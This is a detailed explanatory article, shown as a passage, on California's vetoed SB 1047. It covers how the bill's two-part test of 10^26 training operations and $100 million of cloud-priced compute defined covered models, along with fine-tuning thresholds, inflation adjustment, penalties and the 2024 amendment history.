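# SB 1047's two-part threshold: 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute

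## What SB 1047 was and why it measured training compute

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It never became law, but it would have required companies that train such models to plan for catastrophic misuse or malfunction before training began and to test for it before release. These duties applied only to developers of "covered models". The final version of the bill defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), using computing power that would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

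State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill and introduced it on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors (in California, outside groups that promote a bill alongside its author) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate passed an early version 32–1 in May. The Assembly amended the bill and passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text 30–9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by size and ignored the settings in which people use them. The Legislature did not override the veto.

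The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents. It describes the bill's target as "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That aim explains much of the definition, because Wiener needed a way to pick out models that nobody could test because they had not been built yet.

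### What a developer would have had to do

The duties all concerned "critical harm", as defined in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the text that went to the governor. The term covers mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity count too. The definition excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

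Some of the work came before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and unsafe modification, and had to be able to shut it down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative that the developer controlled, so it did not reach copies that other people had downloaded and ran on their own machines. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, a document setting out:

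- the protections the developer would use
- the tests it would run for critical harms
- the conditions under which it would order a shutdown
- the procedure for changing the protocol.

The bill required the developer to make a senior employee responsible for carrying out the protocol. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy, send that copy to the state's Attorney General, and review the protocol every year.

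Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The legal standard for most of these duties was "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law that does not require a guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

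The bill also set duties that lasted as long as the model stayed in use. From 1 January 2026, it required the developer to hire an independent auditor each year. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the copy of the bill in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Theft of the model's weights would count as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and so would a model acting without a user's request.

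The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 per cent of the value of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

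The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. But a developer with no covered models would have owed none of the duties described above, so much of the dispute over the bill was about how to define a covered model.

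### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication on numbers with decimals. SB 1047's threshold covered "integer or floating-point operations", so arithmetic on whole numbers would have counted too.

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, known as parameters or weights. During training the model predicts the next piece of a text, a program compares the prediction with what the text really has there, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The pieces of text are tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Engineers estimate the compute of such a training run with a rule of thumb:

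training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the arithmetic behind each token. Every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the program works out the correction. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these the rule counts only the parameters in use.)

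Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22, operations. SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 is nearly 1,700 times as large. An example closer to the scale lawmakers had in mind is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee warned that the specifications might not be entirely reliable. A model trained on that many tokens would need about 1.3 trillion parameters, all used for every token, to reach 10^26 operations.

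A total of this kind is easy to confuse with a speed, partly because the abbreviations are so similar. FLOP means operations, while FLOPS or FLOP/s means operations per second. SB 1047 defined a covered model by a total, 10^26 operations, and a computing cluster partly by a speed, a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that just met that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the same job would take about 29 days. The total is the same in both cases, and it would not change if the developer used older chips or rented the machines at a discount.

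### Why lawmakers used it

Training compute was a practical measure for SB 1047 because the bill's first duties applied before training began. A developer could work out from the planned number of parameters and training tokens whether a run would cross the compute threshold. Under a definition based on test results, the developer would not have known whether it needed a safety protocol until there was a model to test.

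The other reason is that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Wiener wrote that the average performance of AI models is predictably related to the number of operations used to train them. He wrote that performance on any individual task also tends to rise with compute, but less predictably. His statement is included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft.

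That qualification matters because the harms in the bill depend on particular abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into the controls of a power grid. A relationship that holds for average performance only loosely predicts any one of them. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations could be poor at all of these tasks, and a model trained with fewer could be good at one.

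Wiener argued that because no developer had yet trained a model using 10^26 operations, nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation without testing for them. He also cited safety tests by developers and independent auditors, without giving details, as evidence that existing models lacked such capabilities but showed warning signs of what substantially larger ones might do. On this reasoning, the compute threshold marks where testing should start, even if models don't become dangerous at that point, and the tests then have to establish whether a given model is dangerous. His claim was more modest than the one critics sometimes attributed to the bill, and easier to defend, but it still assumes that the models most in need of testing will be those trained with the most compute.

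The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that this assumption was uncertain. It thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. It also expected training data and model designs to improve, and found it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with only 10^25 operations would one day be capable of such harm. It added that models trained with 10^26 operations might also turn out to be harmless.

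### Where the figure came from

The 10^26 figure had already appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. He signed it on 30 October 2023, and it appeared in the Federal Register (2023) two days later. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the federal government on the most powerful general-purpose models they were developing or intended to develop. The reports were to describe the training and its security, identify who held the model's weights, and give the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

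Biden's order left it to the Secretary to decide which models were large enough to require reporting, and to update that decision regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of organisms, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

SB 1047 took the 10^26 figure from the federal order, along with the speed of 10^20 operations per second in its definition of a computing cluster. It left out the order's lower figure for biological models. The order required a company above the threshold to send the government information, but SB 1047 went further, requiring the company to take reasonable care against catastrophe and exposing it to a lawsuit if it failed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's threshold matched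 the federal one, which was convenient for companies already preparing to report under the order. The order gives no scientific argument for the figure, so the match is not separate evidence that a safety duty should begin at 10^26.

President Trump revoked the federal precedent, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, in an order reprinted in The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). SB 1047 had failed almost four months earlier, so the revocation played no part in its defeat.

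In mid-2024, every model that legislators knew of had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that, and Wiener's statement also gave about 10^25 operations for the largest. Neither estimate was well sourced. The committee relied on a blog post by an investment fund, Factorial Funds, about Meta's Llama 3 models, and Wiener wrote only that the largest models "are believed" to have used that amount. Still, the two estimates agree on the order of magnitude, which is enough to show that the bill's threshold was set for the next generation of models. The European Union had set a comparable threshold in its AI Act at 10^25, about what the leading models had already used.

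Lawmakers thus had a measure that developers could calculate in advance and a figure that companies already knew from federal policy. President Biden's order and the numerical threshold in the March draft of SB 1047 used only the number of operations. The final text also required the computing power to be worth more than $100 million, so the bill would not have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if its computing power was worth $100 million or less.

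## The two-part test, clause by clause

Section 22602(e) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gives the final definition of a covered model. For a newly trained model, a single sentence sets both the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the cost floor of $100 million. The sentence contains no "and", but it attaches the cost floor to the computing power with the words "the cost of which", so a model has to meet both conditions. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* makes this plainer by joining the conditions with "AND" in capitals.

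A model had to exceed both figures. One trained with exactly 10^26 operations, or with computing power worth exactly $100 million, would have fallen outside the definition. From 1 January 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the dollar amount.

### A notional price

For the $100 million test, the developer had to value its computing power at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", regardless of what it actually spent or whether it rented any cloud compute. Cloud compute is computer time that providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out over the internet.

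Suppose three companies carry out the same training run on the same number of identical chips, starting on the same day. One rents the chips at the advertised rate, another gets a private discount from a cloud provider that owns shares in it, and the third uses its own data centre. All three would compare the same figure with $100 million, even though their actual costs would differ widely.

The blogger thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes a June 2024 wording that made it clearer that the price is hypothetical. That version required a cost that "would exceed" $100 million "if calculated" at average cloud prices. The final text uses "exceeds" and "when calculated", but the calculation is the same.

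The cloud price of a training run can differ greatly from what the run costs the developer. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of estimating training costs. The first, which is close to what SB 1047 required, multiplied the hours the chips ran by a cloud rental price. The second added the hardware's depreciation during the run, based on its purchase price, to the cost of electricity. The cloud method gave results about twice as high on average. The researchers expected it to overstate costs for the leading developers, which usually own their hardware or rent it under private agreements. On that average, a model right at the $100 million threshold would have cost a company with its own chips about $50 million in depreciation and electricity.

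Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the training run cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. SB 1047's $100 million test used neither measure of cost.

The bill also counted only the computing power used to train the model. It excluded salaries, although Cottier and colleagues found that research staff, including their equity, made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs for the four models they studied in detail. It also excluded anything the developer paid for data, and it appears to have excluded experiments and failed runs, since they do not train the final model. The researchers estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, so a model whose final run was worth $100 million might have needed $120 million to $400 million of computing power in all.

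Further training by the same developer is a harder case. After the main run, developers commonly train the model in shorter rounds to follow instructions or refuse certain requests. The definition refers only to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations and does not separate these stages. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi takes the $100 million to include the developer's own fine-tuning, a reading that fits the wording.

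The test used cloud prices at the start of training. If prices halved during a six-month run, the model's status would not change. But the bill's first duties applied before training began, so a developer close to the $100 million threshold would have had to predict the price as well as the number of operations.

The developer made its own assessment, which had to be reasonable. A developer that concluded its model was not covered did not have to send its figures to anyone. The Attorney General could dispute the conclusion in court, but would first have to learn about the training run. Cloud operators' records of their largest customers might have helped, but a company that trained on its own cluster had no outside operator keeping them.

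### From operations to dollars

Cloud providers charge for chips by the hour, so a developer would have to convert operations into hours before pricing them. Take the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that NVIDIA makes for AI work. Its peak speed is about 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit number format common in training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, gives the exact figure as 989 × 10^12. (NVIDIA lists 1,979 × 10^12, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the multiplications and that ordinary training runs do not use.)

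Large training runs do not reach the peak, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Engineers call the share of peak speed that goes into useful work the utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation:

operations per H100 per hour = 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18

hours needed for 10^26 operations = 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million

These are GPU-hours, each of them one chip running for one hour. A developer with 16,000 H100s would need about six months.

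A model trained with just over 10^26 operations is covered if its 70 million GPU-hours are priced at $2 each, for a total of $140 million, but not if they are priced at $1 each, for a total of $70 million. In this example, 10^26 operations cost $100 million at a crossover price of about $1.44 an hour. Above that price, the compute threshold determines which models are covered, and below it, the cost floor does.

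The amount of compute at which a model actually becomes covered, its effective threshold, is therefore the larger of two numbers:

- 10^26 operations
- the number of operations that $100 million buys at the average cloud price.

At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 50 million GPU-hours, or 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the effective threshold stays at 10^26. At $1 per GPU-hour, it buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and a developer could use up to that much compute to train a model without being subject to any of the bill's duties.

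The utilisation figure matters as much as the price. Meta reported between 38 and 43 per cent in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for a model trained on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40 per cent is a fair assumption for a large run on this chip. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56 per cent on a much smaller cluster of 128 H100s. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 50 million GPU-hours, worth just under $100 million at $2 an hour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 21 per cent for steady running on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, and 18 per cent when the slow periods after restarts are included. At 20 per cent, 10^26 operations on H100s would take about 140 million GPU-hours, worth $280 million at the same price.

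If the developer counts the hours that its own chips ran, a company that improves its software can bring a run of just over 10^26 operations below the cost floor without changing the model, while a less efficient company that trains the same model may be covered. The number format has a similar effect. The bill counted 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike, but an H100's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits, so at the same utilisation the run takes half the hours. The developer could instead use the hours that a typical cloud customer would need, which would treat the two companies equally. The Legislature did not specify which method to use.

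### Four hypothetical models

The models below all run on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. They differ in the number of operations and in the average price when training starts.

| Model | Operations | Price per GPU-hour | Value of computing power | Over 10^26? | Over $100 million? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | $2 | $278 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1.2 × 10^26 | $1 | $83 million | Yes | No | No |
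| C | 8 × 10^25 | $2 | $111 million | No | Yes | No |
| D | 5 × 10^25 | $2 | $69 million | No | No | No |

The cost floor excludes model B, which a definition based on compute alone would have covered. Training model B took 50% more operations than training model C. Model C is excluded because its training used fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the computing power was worth more than $100 million.

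With the same chips and utilisation, models B and C could not both exist at the same price, because B requires a price below the crossover and C requires one above it. Either way, the second condition can only remove models from the definition. As thezvi points out, the compute threshold could exempt a model that cost more than $100 million but could never bring in a cheaper one.

### Which market price?

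The bill does not define "average market prices of cloud compute", which can be calculated in more than one way. The result depends on the type of chip and the rental term. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate price indices for nine types of chip, with rental terms from on-demand and one month up to five years. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time. Customers who reserve chips for longer usually pay less per hour, and a developer planning a six-month run on thousands of chips would normally want to reserve them. An on-demand price would therefore tend to overstate the market cost of such a run, and could push a model over the $100 million threshold.

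The indices also cover different sellers. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, combines prices from the largest cloud companies, "neoclouds" (newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips), marketplaces and services that route customers to other sellers. It adds surveys of contract prices and calculates a weighted average. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* uses posted prices for 17 types of GPU at 75 providers and takes the median of the listings available each month. Both are reasonable ways to estimate a market price, but a developer whose training cost is near $100 million could be covered under one and exempt under the other.

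Sarı's figures for November 2026 suggest how much the choice of chip could affect the cost. The median on-demand price per chip was $1.60 an hour for a group from 2020 to 2023 that includes the H100, and $5.45 for a newer group that includes the B300. At the 18 per cent utilisation in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a B300 performs about as many useful operations per hour as the H100 in the example. The same 10^26 operations would then cost about $110 million at the older group's price and about $380 million at the newer group's. The comparison is rough because each group includes chips of very different power and the utilisation figure comes from a single developer.

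Cottier and colleagues priced each model's training compute at the rental rate for the type of chip it used, from the cloud provider its developer was most likely to use. This would be a sensible starting point for a developer, but it uses one provider's price, while the bill required a market average. The method also doesn't work for a company that designs its own chips and doesn't rent them out.

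None of this would matter for a model well past both conditions. Model A, for example, would stay covered unless the price fell below about 72 cents an hour. For a model near the threshold, a court would have to decide whether the developer's choices were reasonable, and the bill did not direct any agency to publish an official price.

### The parallel test for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. Section 22602(e) contains a separate test for it, with lower figures. A fine-tuned model became a new covered model if:

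- the original was itself a covered model
- the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations
- the computing power for the fine-tuning was worth more than $10 million at the average cloud price when fine-tuning began.

The company that did the fine-tuning then became the developer of the new model and took on the duties for it.

On the H100 assumptions above, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million GPU-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 an hour or $21 million at $1. The $10 million condition would start to exempt developers only if the price fell below about 48 cents an hour.

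Most fine-tuning is nowhere near this scale. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for the June hearing, cites a claim by OpenAI that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model with 1.3 trillion parameters, all in use for every token, the rule of thumb gives:

6 × (1.3 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^5) ≈ 1.6 × 10^18 operations

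The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations is about 19 million times what one H100 does in an hour. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee its model's safety after other people had trained it further with up to nearly a third of the compute used in the original run.

The fine-tuning test applies only if the original is a covered model, which leaves a further uncertainty. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another company adds 3 × 10^25. The test does not apply, because the original was too small to be covered. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but it is unclear whether the resulting model was "trained using" more than 10^26 operations.

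#### Copies fine-tuned for less

The bill also had a category for copies and modified versions of a covered model, called "covered model derivatives". The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. According to thezvi, a fine-tune that fell below either of the two figures remained the original developer's responsibility. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* likewise describes a person who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of compute as having no obligations under the bill.

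The definition of a derivative in subdivision (f) does not quite achieve this. It includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, the definition counts a copy fine-tuned within that compute limit as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

| Fine-tuning operations | Value of computing power | Status on a literal reading | Apparent intention |
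|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 × 10^25 | Over $10 million | New covered model | New covered model |
| More than 3 × 10^25 | $10 million or less | Neither | Derivative |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 | Over $10 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 | $10 million or less | Neither | Derivative |

The last row covers almost all fine-tuning by ordinary users, such as spending a few hundred dollars to train a model to ignore its safeguards. The Legislature very likely did not mean to leave these copies out. The June version of the bill did not have this problem because it defined fine-tuned derivatives by the number of operations alone. The drafters probably introduced it later by adding the same $10 million phrase to both definitions, when a derivative needed the reverse condition.

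A court might have corrected the mistake, because Section 7 of the bill called for a liberal construction to carry out its purposes, which would favour the reading in the summary. Even under the literal reading, the original developer's safety and security protocol would still have had to describe how its tests addressed the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning of any size.

### Adjusting the dollar amount for inflation

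From 1 January 2026, the bill would have adjusted "the dollar amount in this subdivision" for inflation every year, to the nearest $100, using the annual California Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers. This index tracks the prices of what households buy and has no direct connection with the price of renting a GPU.

The California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Consumer Price Index (1955-2026)* (2026) gives the annual index as 341.951 for 2024 and 352.508 for 2025, an increase of about 3.1 per cent. If SB 1047 had become law, the first adjustment would have been:

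$100,000,000 × 352.508 ÷ 341.951 = $103,087,284

The cost threshold for 2026, rounded to the nearest $100, is $103,087,300. This raises the crossover price in the H100 example from $1.44 to $1.48 an hour.

Because the clause refers to the latest "annual period ending on December 31", someone might instead compare December 2025 with December 2024, which would give $103,208,900. The words "annual California Consumer Price Index" favour comparing annual figures, and the difference is only about $122,000. A developer that began training in the first days of January 2026 could not yet have calculated the adjusted figure, because the December index was not available.

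The 2025 annual figure also lacks an index for October. The department normally publishes the index for even-numbered months, using regional figures from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Important Notice Regarding the Publication of the California Consumer Price Index* (2025) explains that the bureau could not collect data for October 2025 during the federal government shutdown, so California has no index for that month. The department still published an annual figure, which is all the clause requires.

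It is unclear which dollar amount the clause adjusts. The clause uses the singular, but subdivision (e) contains two amounts, $100 million for initial training and $10 million for fine-tuning. The equivalent clause in the definition of critical harm uses the plural, "dollar amounts". The singular was correct in June, when the bill had no $10 million condition, and the drafters seem not to have changed it when they added one.

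Thezvi and a legal summary in the National Law Review treat both amounts as indexed to inflation. That reading is more sensible, since there is no apparent reason to adjust only one of them. It would have raised the fine-tuning figure to $10,308,700 in 2026.

The $10 million in subdivision (f), which defines a derivative, would have stayed fixed while the matching figure in subdivision (e), which defines a covered model, rose with inflation. The inflation clause in (e) applies only to "this subdivision", and (f) has no such clause. Even if a court had corrected the other mistake in (f), the two figures would have differed by $308,700 in 2026, and probably by more each year after that.

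### Penalties based on the same price

Section 22606 also used the notional price to set the maximum civil penalties. These were 10 per cent of the computing power's value at average cloud prices for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one, so the developer's revenue and actual spending did not affect them. For the smallest newly trained covered model, the maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million, or $10.3 million and $30.9 million with the inflation adjustment for 2026. For model A in the table of hypothetical models, they would be about $28 million and $83 million.

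The penalty clause differs slightly from the definition. It uses prices "at the time of training" rather than at the start, so a price change during a long run might affect the maximum penalty but could not affect coverage. It also omits the words "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so the Attorney General could presumably offer a separate estimate without first showing that the developer's was unreasonable.

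The formula is less clear for a covered model made by fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuning counts, the maximum penalty for a first violation could be as low as $1 million, or about $4 million on the H100 assumptions at $2 an hour. If the original training counts as well, the maximum would be at least $11 million.

In June 2024 the bill based the penalty on a broader set of costs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the penalty as 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30 per cent for later violations. Development costs would include experiments and failed runs. If the state had also priced these at cloud rates, the range from Cottier and colleagues implies a maximum penalty of $12 million to $40 million for a first violation involving a model with a $100 million final run, excluding data costs.

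These percentages limited only the civil penalty. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and a court order. Operators of computing clusters faced civil penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million in total for related violations.

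## How the cost test entered the bill in 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 with a compute threshold but no minimum training cost. He announced the $100 million condition at a town hall on 30 May 2024, nine days after the Senate passed the bill, and added it to the text on 5 June.

The Legislature amended the bill ten times, five times in each chamber, according to the dates in *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) from LegiPlex, a website that tracks legislation. At least five of those amendments changed the definition of a covered model or the related rules on fine-tuning.

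| Version | Chamber | Change to the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Senate | As introduced: more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance |
| 20 March | Senate | Redrafted, with "in 2024" left in the compute threshold by mistake |
| 8 April | Senate | "In 2024" removed from the compute threshold |
| 16 April, 30 April, 16 May | Senate | None |
| 5 June | Assembly | $100 million cost floor added, similar-performance clause removed, 25% rule for fine-tuning added |
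| 20 June | Assembly | Prices taken at the start of training, fixed fine-tuning figure in place of the 25% rule |
| 3 July | Assembly | None |
| 19 August | Assembly | $10 million cost floor added for fine-tuning |
| 22 August | Assembly | Final wording |

### The definition that the Senate passed

The February bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", a phrase the law firm Benesch repeated in a client alert that month. It also covered models that could reasonably be expected to do about as well as such a model on the benchmarks commonly used to compare models, including some that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

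By April the definition had two criteria, and a model had to meet only one. The first was the compute threshold. The second, in the California Legislature's print of 16 April, covered models trained with enough computing power that they "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024".

This second criterion allowed for progress in training methods. Suppose that by 2027 a developer needed only 2 × 10^25 operations to match the benchmark scores that would have taken 10^26 in 2024. The definition would cover its model, even though the computing power would cost only about $28 million at $2 an hour, on the H100 assumptions used earlier.

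The performance test would have been hard to apply. Legislators knew of no model trained with 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to estimate how well such a model would have performed in 2024 and whether its own planned model was likely to match it.

In that comparison, the words "in 2024" fixed the level of performance at what 10^26 operations could achieve that year. They made little sense in the first criterion, where, read literally, they limited the compute threshold to models trained during 2024, before the law could have taken effect. According to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 20 March version, the drafters had meant to remove the words during earlier amendments but had left them in, and Wiener had agreed to take them out.

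He appears to have done so on 8 April. The 16 April print marks its deletions and insertions, and none are in the definition, so the phrase must already have been removed from the first criterion, though it stayed in the second.

The remaining Senate amendments, on 30 April and 16 May, did not change the definition. The California Legislature's 5 June version includes the wording it replaced, which matches the 16 April text word for word. The bill therefore had no cost test when the Senate passed it on 21 May (Orrick, 2024), by 32 votes to 1. It also had none when two Senate committees approved it in April, by votes of 9–0 and 11–0 (Plural Policy, 2024).

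### The objections Wiener was answering

Opponents had argued from the start that the bill would hurt small companies. When Wiener introduced it, Todd O'Boyle of the trade association Chamber of Progress said in a statement, *New state agency would be required to certify AI models*, that red tape would cement "the biggest tech players as winners of the AI race".

Critics worried that both criteria would extend the bill beyond the largest companies. According to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, they feared that many models would soon exceed 10^26 operations and that the similar-performance clause would gradually bring in smaller models too. *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted that the next generation of models, including GPT-5, would cross the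 compute threshold, and called the language of the similar-performance clause "convoluted".

Early versions of the bill required a developer to be able to shut down a covered model, and made the developer responsible for hazardous models that other people derived from the original. This was a problem for open-source developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot switch off other people's copies.

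The policy writer Dean Ball argued that the bill would "outlaw open models". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that no existing open model would be a covered model, and that most future ones would not be either. His claim about existing models was well supported, since none was known to have reached 10^26 operations. His forecast was less certain, because the similar-performance clause would have covered models trained with less compute as training methods improved.

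By late May the opponents also included the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report on the town hall, lists them alongside TechNet. It also reports that Governor Newsom had avoided questions about the bill earlier that week, saying he worried about over-regulation but took AI developers' warnings about risk seriously.

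### The town hall on 30 May

Wiener spoke at the town hall on Thursday 30 May, if Transformer and MultiState are referring to the same remarks by Newsom. Transformer places the town hall on a Thursday in the same week as Newsom's remarks. MultiState's analysis, published in the week of the 5 June amendments, places a speech by Newsom about over-regulation in the previous week.

He announced that a covered model would soon have to meet both a threshold of 10^26 operations and a training cost of at least $100 million. He stressed that the bill applied only to the "absolute largest models". "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, adding that he wanted the bill to be "light touch". Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, said the definition targeted a very small number of companies, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

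Wiener's description was looser than the text that followed, which counted only computing power at cloud prices.

Two of his other promises concerned open-source models. The shutdown requirement would apply only to models in the developer's possession, and a developer would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned.

Wiener said some advocacy groups had asked him to require companies to get a licence before training models above a certain size. He said he had refused because he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train.

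It is unclear how much Newsom's remarks influenced the cost test. Wiener needed the governor's signature, so he had an obvious reason to address Newsom's concern. But Newsom spoke only days before the announcement, and complaints about the bill's effect on startups and smaller models were already months old. MultiState attributes the amendments to concerns raised by industry groups.

### The amendments of 5 June

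The new definition required that training use more than 10^26 operations and that this computing power would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer would reasonably assess that cost "at the time of training". Another clause adjusted the $100 million for inflation from 2026.

Wiener also deleted the similar-performance clause. Under the text the Senate had passed, a model could qualify through either its compute or its expected performance. From 5 June, it had to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost floor.

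The Senate's text covers the 2027 model from the earlier example, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, but the June text does not. The June text would exclude it even with no cost floor, because no model below 10^26 operations could qualify once the similar-performance clause was removed.

The cost floor could exclude only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the H100 assumptions, it excludes none of them unless the price falls below about $1.44 per GPU-hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the deletion would have narrowed the bill immediately, while the cost floor would have had no effect.

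Wiener said in a statement quoted by MultiState that the bill now concentrated on "well-resourced developers" while "leaving startups free to innovate without any new burdens". He said it was still a "work in progress". According to MultiState, supporters of regulation objected that the narrower scope watered the bill down.

#### The 25% rule for fine-tuning

Before June, almost any model built from an existing one counted as a "derivative model", except one trained entirely independently. The main duties applied only to developers of covered models that were not derivatives, so a company could have taken an existing model, trained it for ten times as long as the original developer had, and argued that the result was a derivative. Meanwhile, the original developer needed a safety protocol that provided assurance that it would not enable anyone to produce a hazardous derivative.

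Under the 5 June version, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 per cent of the computing power used to train the original did not count as a derivative. Mowshowitz, quoted by MultiState, said this moved responsibility from the original developer to whoever did the additional training.

The bill's wording did not quite complete that transfer. A heavily fine-tuned model was not a derivative, but nobody owed duties for it unless it also met the definition of a covered model. Suppose a developer trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and another company fine-tuned it with 4 × 10^25. The new model would exceed 10^26 operations only if a court counted the original training as well. Otherwise, neither company would have been responsible for the new model.

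#### Other changes for open-source developers

Wiener kept his promise on shutdowns by limiting the requirement to models in the custody, control or possession of the original developer or a computing cluster's operator. The new text also excluded models obtained under a licence available to anyone without negotiation, as open-source licences usually are.

He also relaxed the limited duty exemption, which freed a developer from most duties if its model lacked hazardous capabilities. Before the change, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such capabilities. Afterward, it had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have them and would not come close to having them. The bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

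### A fixed price date and a fixed fine-tuning figure

On 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill with further amendments, which appeared in the printed text two days later. The amendments changed the date for pricing compute from "the time of training" to "the start of training".

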